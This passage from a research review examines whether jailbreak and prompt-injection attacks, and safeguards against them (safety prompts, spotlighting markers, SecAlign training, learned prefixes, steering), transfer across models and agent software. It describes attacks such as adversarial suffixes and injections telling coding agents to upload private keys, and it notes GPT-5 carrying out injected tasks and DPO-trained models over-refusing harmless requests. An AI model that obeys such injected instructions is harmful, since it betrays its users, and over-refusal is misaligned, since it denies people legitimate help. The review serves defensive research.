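Most of this evidence concerns transfer between requests on a single model. Ball and colleagues tested transfer between models on only one pair, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 3B. Suffixes from Llama, the harder model to break, worked better on Qwen than Qwen's did on Llama, which matches the pattern in the competitions. The push also predicted success from Llama to Qwen, but too few suffixes worked from Qwen to Llama to show any pattern. When the researchers changed their program to favor a larger push, the success rate on Llama rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings. The refusal direction seems to play some causal role, but most suffixes still failed with a larger push.

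Describing refusal as a single direction is also a simplification. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B and found that even five directions together did not fully capture refusal in general contexts.

Still, the refusal direction suggests how safety training could leave the same gap in many models. If training makes refusal depend on a narrow internal signal, an attack that weakens the signal will work regardless of what the rest of the model is like. Xu and colleagues describe another possible gap. Their best-transferring attack gets the model to begin its answer by agreeing, and they attribute its success to the tendency to continue a text in the way it started, which all language models learn in pre-training. Angell and colleagues doubt that gaps in safety training are the whole explanation, since their student models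 became more like the teacher without being trained on any of its refusals.

### Attacks that fit only their source

In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) investigated why attacks fail to transfer. They estimated how much each part of a prompt affects the model's reading of the prompt's intent by deleting that part and measuring how the model's prediction changed. In one example, a suffix built on Llama-2-7B accounted for 63% of the total effect on that model, leaving little for the harmful words, but only 35% on the larger Llama-2-13B. Swapping the two halves of the suffix reduced its share to 40% even on the source model. Lin and colleagues conclude that the attack program fits a suffix so closely to the source model's parameters, and to one exact word order, that the suffix loses its effect on other models.

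They then compared such suffixes with readable prompts written by another automated method, using Llama-2-7B as the source for both:

| Target model | Success of suffixes | Success of readable prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 1.4% | 56.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.7% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4 | 27.2% | 85.6% |
| Vicuna-13B | 92.3% | 79.6% |

The readable prompts transferred more evenly, as the explanation predicts. But a close fit to the source model cannot explain all the results in the suffix column. Vicuna-13B is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, so it had the same pre-training as the Llama-2-13B chat model in the top row, but its later training made it much less likely to refuse. Ball and colleagues note that it answers some harmful requests without a suffix, so some of the 92.3% may not be due to the suffixes. The success rule also counted any response without a stock refusal phrase, which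 tends to overstate success, but a separate harmfulness score also showed a large gap between the two models.

The top row shows weak transfer between two similar models, whereas Angell and colleagues found no such pair. They did not test Llama 2, though, and most of their 33 attack methods used readable text or encodings rather than machine-made suffixes. They also measured whether two models rank attacks in the same order, which can happen even when almost no attack succeeds on one of them. The two studies are compatible if readable attacks exploit what similar models have in common and suffixes mostly exploit details of the source model.

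Lin and colleagues tested their explanation by designing an attack that avoids a close fit. It replaces words in the request instead of adding a suffix. By the refusal-phrase rule, it succeeded at least 93% of the time on each of their six target models. When success also required GPT-4 to judge the responses harmful, the rate on GPT-4 fell from 97.7% to 63.6%. That is still high, but replacing words in a request can also change its meaning, so the comparison with suffixes is not entirely fair.

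### Inputs and internals

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, instead distinguish attacks on a model's input from attacks on its internal numbers. Two networks can give the same answer to every input but arrange their internal numbers differently, as if one were a rotated copy of the other. Any input that fools one must then fool the other, but a change made directly to the internal numbers can work on one and fail on the other because the same change points in a different direction in each network.

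In the proof, the first network represents an input x as φ(x) and multiplies that by a list of weights w to get its answer, w·φ(x). The second network uses rotated representations and weights that undo the rotation, so its answers are identical. If an attacker adds the same change δ to both networks' representations, the first network's answer shifts by w·δ and the second's by w·Qδ, where Q is the rotation. For a random rotation of H numbers, the strongest attack on the first network shifts the second's answer by about √(2/(πH)) as much on average, and half the time in the opposite direction. With 4,096 numbers, as in Llama 3 8B, this is about 1%.

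Real models do not give identical answers, but Gupta and colleagues' experiments mostly agreed with the proof. They attacked eight language models by feeding in strings of numbers in place of words, and these attacks rarely worked on another model. The same reasoning could explain why image attacks on vision-language models failed to transfer in Schaeffer and colleagues' tests. A picture reaches the language component of those models as numbers, not words, so altering it resembles altering the model's internals. When Gupta and colleagues attacked vision-language models with text suffixes instead, some suffixes transferred, with success rates on other models ranging from 0% to 100%.

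### The role of chance in training

Even models with the same data and the same safety training can have different weaknesses. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, compared 150 small models of one billion parameters each. The models came from 25 sets of pre-training data, with three pre-training runs on each set. Runs on the same data differed in their random starting values and in the order of the data. Chang and colleagues then gave every model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples. They tried 3,212 jailbreak prompts on each model, 20 times each, and compared how often each prompt got past a refusal:

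| What the two models share, besides safety training | Correlation between their weaknesses | Chance that a prompt that almost always works on one also does on the other |
|---|---|---|
| The same pre-training run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The same data, but different runs | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither data nor run | 0.779 | 58.7% |

The correlation is fairly high even in the bottom row, partly because every model tends to refuse the bluntest requests and to fail against the strongest jailbreaks. The common safety training may also contribute. Surprisingly, the data had little effect on which prompts worked. A new run on the same data changed a model's weaknesses almost as much as a new run on different data. But the data accounted for about half of the variation between models in how often they failed.

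These models are small, and larger ones might behave differently. The automatic judge also missed many refusals. It put the average success rate at 53%, which Chang and colleagues corrected to 28% after checking a sample by hand. Their own labels on four of the models showed a similar drop between runs, so judge error is unlikely to explain the result. Since the models are public, other researchers could check whether their neighbor overlap is also higher within a run than between runs, as Angell and colleagues' explanation would suggest.

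Chang and colleagues also compared the refusal directions of 12 models, four from each of three pre-training runs on the same data. Directions from different runs were almost perpendicular, and removing another run's direction from a model had practically no effect on its refusals. The researchers then calculated a rotation that lined up one model's internal numbers with the other's. After this rotation, removing the other model's direction had on average 90% of the effect of removing the model's own. Models from different runs thus seem to refuse in a similar way, but each stores the signal in its own arrangement, much as in Gupta and colleagues' proof.

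### What this suggests for safeguards

These studies measured attacks, so we can only infer from them whether safeguards transfer. The inference is strongest for safeguards that act on a model's internal numbers, for example by strengthening its refusal direction. Such a safeguard should do little or nothing if installed unchanged on a model from another pre-training run. A developer would have to find the direction again on the new model or calculate a rotation to convert the old one. Chang and colleagues' experiment comes close to testing this, although it removed refusals rather than adding them, as a safeguard would.

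Safety instructions reach a model as text, so they can have some effect on any model, just as text attacks can. If similar models react alike to jailbreaks, they may also react alike to instructions. A company could then put more trust in results from a similar model, but low similarity would be no reason to assume that results won't transfer. Even for similar models, the evidence concerns which attacks are strongest. It is therefore better support for predicting which attacks will remain a problem than for predicting how many percentage points a safeguard will take off their success rates.

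The results suggest that developers should test safety training again after each new pre-training run. Chang and colleagues ranked 91 jailbreak templates on each model. When two models came from separate pre-training runs on the same data, the same template worked best on both in only 27% of pairs. The figure was 67% when the models shared a pre-training run and only the safety training was repeated. A developer who trains a model specifically to resist the template that works best on it would therefore often miss the one that works best on the next model.

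Tramèr and colleagues examined an image classifier that its developers had trained on attacks to make it more resistant. The training had barely moved the points at which the classifier changed its answers, and attacks built on an unprotected classifier still worked against it. They suggest that this kind of training can make new attacks harder to find without removing the underlying weakness. If the same happens in language models, testing only with attacks built on the protected model will overstate the safeguard effect, so testers should also try attacks built on other models.

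Angell and colleagues recommend filters outside the model, because an attacker can use a model's harmless answers to build an imitation and then develop attacks on it. They did not test any filters, and a filter is often a language model with its own weaknesses. If it resembles the main model, it may miss the same attacks. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) tries to make use of shared weaknesses by testing prompts on small models before they reach the main one. It gives the example of a jailbreak that worked on both a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and a model with only 125 million parameters. This kind of safeguard needs small models that fail on the same attacks as the main model, whereas an ordinary filter needs to catch those attacks.

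## The same safety instructions given to different models

Written instructions are easy to move between models, which makes their effects simple to compare. Researchers can give several models the same wording and run the same attacks with and without it. The results so far look contradictory. In one study, stricter instructions stopped about three quarters of the successful attacks, while in another, a safety prompt changed almost nothing on average and seemed to make some models worse.

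### How written safeguards are meant to work

A safety prompt gives the model general rules, such as refusing harmful requests and stopping before it deletes files. A warning about prompt injection is narrower and tells the model to ignore any instructions in the emails, files or web pages it reads. Both depend on the model noticing that a rule applies and following it.

Markers, which researchers also call spotlighting, show the model which text comes from outside. In the email contest described in *LLMail-Inject* (2025), the organizers put labels with random endings around the emails, replaced the spaces with a short random string, and told the model not to follow instructions in text marked this way. A reminder, or "sandwiching", repeats the user's task after the untrusted text to keep the model on that task.

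Attackers who can adjust their approach often get past these measures. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), markers and reminders kept the attack success rate as low as 1% on a standard set of fixed attacks, but human participants still produced 265 successful attacks against markers and 178 against reminders. The main comparisons below used attacks that nobody had adapted to the safeguard, so they probably overstate the protection, though they can still show how an effect varies between models.

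### One safety prompt on 13 models

*MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) contains 245 test cases in which an agent uses real external tools, for example to look up stock holdings or manage a code repository. The tools connect to the model through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard introduced by Anthropic. Each case contains one of 20 types of attack. Some change a tool's description, some tamper with messages between the agent and its tools, and some arrive in the user's request. Without a safeguard, attack success rates ranged from 29.8% on Qwen3-235B to 48.2% on o4-mini.

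The researchers then put the same safety prompt before every request. It told the model to refuse malicious requests, to stop if an operation would damage files or expose passwords, and to watch for unusual tool calls. The overall attack success rate barely moved, from 39.9% to 38.7%. It fell on seven models and rose on six, including these:

| Model | Attack success rate without the prompt | Change in points | Change in cases (of 245) |
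|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 48.2% | −8.98 | −22 |
| Grok-4 | 40.4% | −2.86 | −7 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | −0.81 | −2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.1% | +0.01 | 0 |
| Kimi K2 | 37.6% | +5.30 | +13 |

One case is worth 0.41 points, so the "increase" of 0.01 on Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a rounding difference. Zong and colleagues tested the average change, not the change on each model, and it was not statistically significant (p = 0.29, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the prompt had no effect). A rough test on the number of cases gives p = 0.045 for o4-mini and 0.23 for Kimi K2. Even the o4-mini result is weak evidence, because with 13 models the chance of getting at least one p-value below 0.05 by luck is almost 50%. Detecting a five-point change reliably would take roughly 1,500 cases with the prompt and as many without it.

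The variation between models is also about what we would expect from chance. The study's effect size implies that the 13 changes had a standard deviation of about 3.9 points. If the prompt had no effect on any model, two independent sets of 245 cases would give changes with a standard deviation of about 4.4 points. This comparison is rough because both sets used the same cases, which should reduce the chance variation. All four open models were among the six that got worse, which would happen about 2% of the time if those six were a random selection. This hints at a real difference, but the pattern was noticed only after the results were known.

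The effect depended much more clearly on the class of attack. Attacks in which the user's request makes a tool run harmful code succeeded 21.5 points less often with the prompt, and 11 of the 13 models improved. The success rate fell by 21.4 points for theft of passwords and keys, and by 10.8 for attempts to gain lasting remote access. But attacks that offer a malicious tool under almost the same name as a trusted one succeeded 9.4 points more often, and attacks that advertise a tool as the best choice succeeded 7.3 points more often. Nine models got worse on each of these two classes. The increases are less certain than the decreases, because a test of 20 classes will produce about one result as significant as these increases by chance.

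The prompt mentions dangerous commands and passwords but doesn't cover choosing between similar tools, which may explain the mixed results. The three classes that improved make up 29 of the 245 cases and lowered the overall rate by about 2.1 points. The two that got worse make up 45 cases and raised it by about 1.5 points. A different mix of attacks would therefore have made the same prompt look useful or harmful, even on the same 13 models.

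### Stricter instructions and markers on five models

In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested agents that run commands in a terminal, as coding assistants do. They wrote 40 tasks and 56 injections, and hid the injections in places such as files and program output. A typical injection is an instruction to upload a private key or to give an account administrator rights.

Across 19 models without safeguards, a judge model counted an average of 19.6% of attacks as successful. Rates ranged from 3.2% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 41.9% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, though the Claude figure is misleadingly low because a spending limit cut runs short. Newer models were not always safer. Attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time on GPT-5, compared with 8.4% on the smaller GPT-5 Nano. GPT-5 also completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, apparently because it often took the injected instructions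 for part of the job and did both.

Nguyen and colleagues then tested safeguards on five of the models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen3 4B. The strictest instructions told the model to follow only the task inside a pair of brackets and to ignore instructions anywhere else. Together, these instructions and a short reminder of the rule after every command lowered the average attack success rate by 43.9 points, from 58.2% to 14.3%. Putting markers around everything the agent read, with a line telling it not to obey untrusted data, lowered the rate by 32.5 points.

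The starting rate was high because the researchers used 20 attacks on up to ten tasks where agents were most vulnerable. A 43.9-point drop is impossible on the full set of tasks, where the starting rate was only 19.6%. If the relative reduction were the same there, the rate would fall by about 15 points.

Markers lowered the attack success rate on all five models. The stricter instructions reduced it most on Gemini, by 68.6 points, and the lowest remaining rate was 1.4% on Qwen3 4B, or about 2 runs in 140. If the overall figure is a simple average of the five models, the reduction on the other four averaged about 38 points.

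The comparisons are not perfectly matched. The tests of the written safeguards on GPT-4o-mini, Gemma and Qwen2.5 covered only seven of the ten tasks, while the starting rate seems to cover all ten. The three missing tasks were the least vulnerable, so the starting rate is probably too low and the true effect on these models somewhat larger. Gemini's starting rate covers only 70 of 200 possible combinations of task and attack, which makes its 68.6-point result less certain.

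The effect on usefulness varied even more. Nguyen and colleagues measured the share of user tasks that the agent completed while under attack, and give these changes for three of the models:

| Model | Stricter instructions | Markers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +42.4 points | not given |
| GPT-4o-mini | +8.6 points | −3.6 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | −16.9 points | −18.3 points |

A safeguard can raise this figure by keeping the agent from abandoning the user's task for the attacker's, which is probably what happened on Gemini. Gemma's losses could mean that it also ignored text it needed, such as setup instructions in a project file. *SecFid* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can avoid obeying injected text either by treating it as data or by silently dropping it, and that ordinary security tests count both as success. INFUSE included no attack-free runs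 with safeguards, so it does not show how the instructions affect the agent's work when there is no attack.

### The same model in different agent software

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether their attacks depended on the program that runs the model. They took 456 attacks that had succeeded in Mini-SWE-Agent, the simple agent program they had used so far, and replayed them on the same models in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 102 (22.4%) succeeded again, with rates ranging from 9.3% for GPT-5 Nano in Codex CLI to 35.7% for Gemini 3 Flash in Claude Code. For 90 attacks replayed on GPT-4o-mini in both products, the success rates were 22.2% and 17.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

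Some of the 456 attacks would probably have failed on a second try in the original program too. GPT-4o-mini accounts for more than half of the replays, and it completed only 21% of the users' tasks in Claude Code and 14% in Codex CLI. It may have failed at the attacker's task for the same reasons. The commercial software therefore probably provides less protection than the 22.4% suggests.

The replay used none of the written safeguards, so it measures whether attacks carry over to new software, not whether a safeguard's effect does. It still affects what a buyer should expect, because if far fewer attacks succeed in a commercial agent, instructions that cut the attack success rate by 44 points in Mini-SWE-Agent will have far fewer successful attacks to prevent.

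### Markers against blunt and disguised attacks

A smaller study found that markers did not help every model. Pai (2026), in *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks*, gave three models financial, legal and general documents to analyze. Some documents contained a blunt command to ignore the user's instructions. In others, the attack imitated the professional language around it, for instance as an analyst's comment recommending a different conclusion. Pai ran 90 trials of each kind on each model:

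| Model | Blunt attacks, without → with markers | Disguised attacks, without → with markers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% → 0% | 14.4% → 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 38.9% → 11.1% | 21.1% → 20.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.1% → 15.6% | 22.2% → 23.3% |

Pai's numbers are too small to support the conclusion that markers halve the success of disguised attacks on Haiku and do nothing on Llama. The drop on Haiku, from 13 successes to 6, could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.15), and the gap between the effects on the two models is about 9 points, plus or minus about 15. The only change in the table that is clearly more than chance is the drop on Gemini under blunt attacks. Someone who tested only blunt attacks would conclude that markers help on Gemini but not on Haiku, while the results for disguised attacks suggest the opposite.

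Reminders did no better. Against disguised attacks, they left Llama's rate unchanged and lowered Gemini's by one point. Markers also seemed to make Llama less useful. It completed 68.3% of legitimate tasks with them, down from 75.0%, while the other two models' completion rates changed little.

Two other studies report changes in both directions. *VPI-Bench* (2025) added one defensive prompt to several agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The attack success rate fell for some combinations of model and website and rose for others, with no significant effect overall. In *The Model Knows Better* (2026), a study of multi-agent medical systems, a hardened system prompt changed the share of harmful answers by at most 5 percentage points and raised it in some setups. With changes this small, it takes many trials to tell whether a prompt does harm or has no effect.

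### A product recommendation that backfired

In *The Injection Paradox*, Paeng (2026) asked models to recommend wireless earbuds using 40 Korean-language documents, one of which contained a planted instruction to recommend a product from the brand Edifier. The attack worked on GPT-4o-mini, raising the share of trials with Edifier in the top two from 17% to 40%. It backfired on the two Claude models, where the share fell from 54% to 8% on Opus 4.6 and from 26% to 8% on Sonnet 4.6.

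The Claude models seem to have penalized the whole brand for the planted instruction, although its other three documents were unaltered. When Paeng replaced the tampered document with a review of another brand, Opus still recommended Edifier 28% of the time. A rival could exploit this by planting crude injections in a competitor's reviews. A successful safeguard would therefore have to raise the product's recommendation rate back to its original level on the Claude models, but lower it on GPT-4o-mini.

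Paeng tried four safeguards in the system prompt, with 50 trials of each on both Claude models:

| Safeguard | Edifier in top two, Opus 4.6 | Edifier in top two, Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| No injection, for comparison | 54% | 26% |
| Injection, no safeguard | 8% | 8% |
| General warning about advertising and manipulation | 12% | 2% |
| Warning about injected instructions | 20% | 6% |
| The same warning plus product criteria | 34% | 6% |
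| Product criteria only | 36% | 22% |

Only the last safeguard moved both models in the same direction. It tells the model to judge by noise cancellation, battery life, price and similar features, and doesn't mention attacks. Opus recovered 28 of the 46 points it had lost and Sonnet recovered 14 of 18, so Opus gained twice as many points but Sonnet regained a larger share of its loss. The effect on Opus is well beyond chance, but the gain on Sonnet is less certain (p ≈ 0.09).

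The combination of warning and criteria gives the strongest evidence that two models responded differently. It raised the rate by 26 points on Opus and lowered it by 2 on Sonnet, a 28-point gap that is too large to attribute to chance with 50 trials per cell. A company that tested only on Opus would have seen almost no difference between the last two safeguards (34% and 36%). If it then chose the one with the warning and moved to Sonnet, it would have lost nearly all the benefit.

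### Which explanations have been tested

Different starting rates explain some of the variation. Markers could not lower Haiku's rate under blunt attacks because it was already zero. But a low starting rate can only shrink an effect, not reverse it. In MCP-SafetyBench, GPT-5 and Kimi K2 had identical rates without the safety prompt, but with it, GPT-5's rate fell and Kimi K2's rose. It is possible that neither change is real, but if both are, the starting rate cannot explain why they went in opposite directions.

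Pai suggests that Llama 3.1 8B follows instructions too poorly for markers to help, and notes that the model never mentioned the markers in the trials where they failed. Zhang and Yang gave a similar explanation for why their identity-checking procedure failed on weaker models. Neither study tested this explanation by measuring how well each model follows instructions in general. A small model can still benefit from safety instructions, since Qwen3 4B, the smallest of INFUSE's five models, ended with the lowest attack success rate under the strict instructions. Following instructions well may also make a model more vulnerable. Zong and colleagues found that attacks tended to succeed more often against models that completed more tasks, and suggest that such models carry out malicious instructions as readily as legitimate ones.

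Poor instruction following also can't explain every difference between models. Nguyen and colleagues adapted a permission system that blocks commands outside an approved list, so it doesn't rely on the model to obey a rule. The system made no clear difference to the attack success rate on four models, but on Claude Sonnet 4.6 the rate rose from 6.5% to 27.1%, for reasons the study does not establish.

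A conflict with existing training is the most plausible explanation for the earbud results. If training already makes a model treat anything near an injection as suspect, a further warning may reinforce that tendency. Adding the warning to the product criteria cut the rate from 22% to 6% on Sonnet, which fits this explanation, but made almost no difference on Opus. Paeng ruled out a simpler explanation, that the models had missed the injection. When told to check every document before answering, both models identified the injection in all trials, and in 96% they said they would treat the product fairly. Opus then recommended it in 4% of trials and Sonnet in none. But Paeng did not compare versions of a model with different safety training, so the role of training remains a hypothesis. Claude Haiku 4.5, from the same family, showed no significant drop.

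Differences between the models may not be the main reason INFUSE and MCP-SafetyBench reached such different results. INFUSE's instructions gave the agent one simple rule, repeated after every command, and every attack tried to make the agent break that rule. MCP-SafetyBench's prompt was a long list of dangers, shown once, that left out many of the attacks. None of the five models on which INFUSE tested its instructions was among the 13 in MCP-SafetyBench, and the attacks and wording also differed. To separate these causes, researchers would have to test both sets of instructions on the same models against both sets of attacks.

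## Safeguards trained into a model

Unlike a written instruction, a trained safeguard is a change to one model's parameters, so a developer who wants the same protection in another model usually has to train that model too. The training examples and the procedure for using them can carry over.

### Refusal training, always on or on demand

Many recipes use direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt. In refusal training, the prompt is a harmful request, the preferred answer declines it and the rejected answer complies. Training adjusts the model to increase this margin:

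margin = log(new / original probability of the preferred answer) − log(new / original probability of the rejected answer)

If training doubles the probability of the refusal and halves that of the harmful answer, the margin rises from 0 to log 4, or about 1.4. But the training examples cover only some prompts, and the model may start refusing harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones.

*SafeRI* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared DPO with an adapter on four models that accept images and text. The adapter is a small set of added parameters trained to break off a risky answer and continue safely. In one version, the adapter was always on. In the other, called SafeRI, a classifier reads the model's internal numbers before each token (a word or piece of a word) and estimates the probability that the answer is about to become unsafe. If the estimate exceeds 0.8, the adapter switches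 on for the next eight tokens.

Each cell below gives the average score on five safety tests, then the average on three tests of general ability. Both are out of 100, and higher is better.

| Model | Unmodified | DPO | Adapter always on | SafeRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.6 / 67.9 | 88.9 / 45.0 | 89.4 / 60.4 | 88.9 / 67.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 87.6 / 66.3 | 84.2 / 48.5 | 87.8 / 57.2 | 88.3 / 64.9 |
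| Qwen3.5-2B | 86.5 / 61.1 | 83.2 / 40.3 | 84.7 / 44.8 | 87.7 / 62.2 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 83.5 / 59.5 | 86.7 / 45.8 | 85.6 / 54.8 | 84.3 / 58.9 |

A company that tested only on Llama would choose DPO for safety, but DPO lowered the safety scores of the two small Qwen models. Much of that drop probably comes from refusing too often. After DPO, the 4B model scored 100% on two tests of harmful image prompts but dropped 13 points on a test that mixes harmful requests with harmless lookalikes. It also dropped about 9 points on a set of plainly harmful requests, which over-refusal cannot explain. DPO reduced general ability by 14 to 23 points on all four models, a more consistent effect than its safety benefit.

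SafeRI raised the average safety score of every model tested, by 2.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and by 0.7 to 1.2 points for the others. Ma and colleagues chose the threshold and the eight-token window using the 9B model, partly from its results on the same tests, so some of its larger gain may come from tuning. That gain disappeared with a 12-token window. SafeRI's apparent improvement of the 2B model's general ability is also doubtful, because the model's score rose by 9 points on one test but fell on the other two.

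### Training a model to ignore injected instructions

*SecAlign* (2024) uses DPO to train models to resist prompt injection. The researchers take an ordinary example, such as an instruction with a document to work on, and insert an unrelated instruction from another example into the document. The preferred answer follows the user's instruction, and the rejected answer follows the inserted one. A program can build these pairs because the data already contains both answers.

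The researchers trained five open models this way. On two of them they also tried written safeguards, which gives a direct comparison with the instructions in the previous section. The figures are the success rates of whichever simple attack worked best:

| Safeguard | Llama3-8B-Instruct | Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 75% |
| Warning about malicious users | 38% | 78% |
| Reminder of the task after the document | 55% | 38% |
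| One worked example of ignoring an injection | 0.5% | 45% |
| SecAlign training | 0% | 0% |

The written safeguards ranked differently on the two models, while the training stopped these attacks on both. It also reduced the success rate of much stronger attacks, which a program had optimized separately for each model, from 89% to 1% on Mistral-7B-Instruct and from 97% to 8% on Llama3-8B-Instruct. The reductions are almost equal, at 88 and 89 percentage points, but the remaining success rate was eight times as high on Llama. The training also seemed to do little harm to the models' general abilities. Two other versions of these models lost 3.2 and 2.2 points on MMLU, a test of exam questions in 57 subjects.

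However, *May I have your Attention?* (2025) reports breaking safeguards of this kind with attacks designed around the model's architecture.

*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) found a problem with the recipe after training a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, and testing it as an agent that uses tools. The original recipe always puts the injected instruction at the end of the document, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In many agents the last instruction is the user's request, because the system prompt comes before it. In one example the trained model gave an empty response to such a request. *SecAlign* had warned that its tests of usefulness contained only one legitimate instruction each.

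Chen and colleagues therefore put about half of the injections at the beginning of the document. They also replaced the old training answers with new ones, and compared three sources for them:

| Position of injections | Source of training answers | User tasks completed (AgentDojo) | Attack success (AgentDojo) | Attack success (InjecAgent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 59.8% | 14.7% | 53.8% |
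| End only | The model itself | 15.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Beginning or end | The model itself | 84.5% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| Beginning or end | An older OpenAI model | 15.5% | 0% | 2.4% |
| Beginning or end | GPT-5 | 57.7% | 7.7% | 28.5% |

The two rows with 0% attack success on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks, also have the lowest usefulness, and an agent that does almost nothing will rarely carry out an attack. Training on GPT-5's answers preserved usefulness but protected the model much less than training on its own answers, even though GPT-5 is more capable. Chen and colleagues suggest that some of the training on another model's answers goes toward imitating that model's style.

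The tests changed along with model size, so the results do not establish that the recipe is safe for small models and harmful for large ones. *DefenseComposer* (2026) shows why the small models could not have revealed the problem. It tested Llama-3.1-8B on AgentDojo tasks with and without the improved training, and the attack success rate was 0% both times. Without attacks, each version completed only 2 of 40 tasks, and in one failed run the unmodified model could not produce a properly formatted tool request. Results from a model that completes so few tasks cannot show whether the safeguard works or how much it reduces performance.

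### A learned prefix on Llama and Aya

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers before processing it. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) put 50 extra lists, corresponding to no real words, in front of every input and trained only those lists, leaving the model's parameters unchanged. For Llama-2-7B, this prefix contains about 200,000 numbers, or 0.003% of the model's size, so a vendor could send it to customers as a file of less than 5 megabytes.

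To train the prefix, they first had the model imitate answers from a safer "teacher" model. They then applied DPO, with the teacher's answer as the preferred one and the original model's toxic answer as the rejected one. They trained a separate prefix for each of three models and counted a prompt as toxic if at least one of five answers was:

| Model | Toxic prompts, before → after | MMLU, before → after |
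|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 92.5% → 18.3% | 45.7% → 45.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 85.8% → 23.3% | 66.0% → 65.9% |
| Aya-23-8B | 88.3% → 1.7% | 49.4% → 44.0% |

The two Llama models lost almost no general knowledge, while Aya lost 5.4 points. Aya may lose knowledge more easily, but its prefix also reduced toxicity much further, to below its teacher's 7.5%. Arif and colleagues suggest that reducing toxicity this far also reduces general knowledge. To separate the two explanations, they could train each prefix until the models are equally toxic and then compare how much knowledge each model lost.

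The exact sizes of the drops in toxicity are uncertain. In another test in the study, with 25 answers per prompt, the patched Llama-3 was toxic on 45.8% of prompts and Llama-2 on 12.5%. More answers per prompt should have raised the Llama-2 figure above 18.3%, so the tests must have differed in some other way. The drop is large in every version of the test, but the ranking of Llama-2 and Aya is less certain.

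The teacher did not have to come from the same family as the model being patched. Llama-2 gave toxic answers to 18.3% of prompts with a Llama-2 teacher, 8.3% with an Aya teacher and 5.0% with a Llama-3 teacher. This seems to contradict Chen and colleagues' result with GPT-5. One difference is that GPT-5 wrote both the preferred and the rejected answers in Chen and colleagues' study, whereas Arif and colleagues took the rejected answers from the model they were patching. Perhaps the rejected answers need to come from the model being patched, while the preferred answers can come from another model. Neither study tested this directly.

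Arif and colleagues also trained prefixes to make models refuse harmful requests. They started with versions of Gemma, Mistral and Llama 3 that they had fine-tuned to follow instructions, including harmful ones. The attack success rate fell from about 70% to 0% on all three. By this measure the method transferred perfectly, but the tests used only harmful requests, so a prefix that made the model refuse everything would also score 0%.

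### Moving a steering direction between models

Steering changes a model's internal numbers while it runs, for example by adding the refusal direction described earlier. It is the one safeguard in this section that researchers have tried to move directly, without training the new model. They first need a way to translate one model's internal numbers into the other's. *PRISM* (2026) feeds the same harmless inputs to a small model and a larger one from the same family, then fits a linear map between them:

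large model's numbers ≈ W × small model's numbers + b

The map can then translate a direction from the small model to the large one, and fitting the map requires no harmful prompts. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) instead translates one model's activations into the other model's activation space, applies the steering there, and translates the resulting change back.

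Translation has worked best between related models. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) moved directions from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to the 8-billion version, where most had similar effects. The method requires the two models to represent their output vocabulary similarly. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) used LLaDA, which fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. A direction that suppressed refusals in English also worked in Chinese on the same model, and vice versa, but it had no measurable effect on other types of model.

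Much of this work is on removing refusals, because the result is easy to measure. Adding protection is harder to judge, because applying a direction too strongly also makes the model refuse harmless requests. A developer who successfully transfers a direction to a new model would still have to set its strength there.

### Later training and new versions

A trained safeguard can also weaken when its own model changes. *SecAlign* leaves open whether its protection survives further fine-tuning, which many companies use to adapt a model to their business. Arif and colleagues' experiments with several patches on Llama-2 give reason for concern. A prefix trained against toxicity lowered the share of toxic prompts from 100% to 43%, but the share rose to 58% when they trained the same prefix further to reduce gender bias, even though half of the new examples repeated the toxicity training. It reached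 85% after a third round of training, on harmful requests. Averaging separately trained prefixes did even worse, leaving toxicity at about its original level.

These experiments changed only a small prefix, which has less room for several safeguards than a whole model does, so ordinary fine-tuning may damage earlier safeguards less. The results still show that a developer who adds one safeguard should retest the earlier ones.

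A safeguard may also fail to transfer to a new version of the same model. If the supplier has repeated the pre-training, a learned prefix may fit the new version no better than the refusal directions that Chang and colleagues moved unchanged between training runs. SafeRI's classifier would need checking even after a smaller update because, like the probes that Shire and Kim tested, it relies on a fixed threshold.

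### Cheaper serving

An operator can change how a model runs without changing its parameters. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which contain many small subnetworks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. An operator can make such a model faster by using even fewer experts per token, sometimes by changing one line of settings.

Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026), in *SafeStart*, tested this on nine open models with 472 harmful requests. Keeping about two thirds of the usual experts made generation up to 28% faster and cost at most 1.8 points on MMLU, so an operator who checked only accuracy would see little wrong. Under a jailbreak that tells the model not to refuse, the attack success rates moved in both directions:

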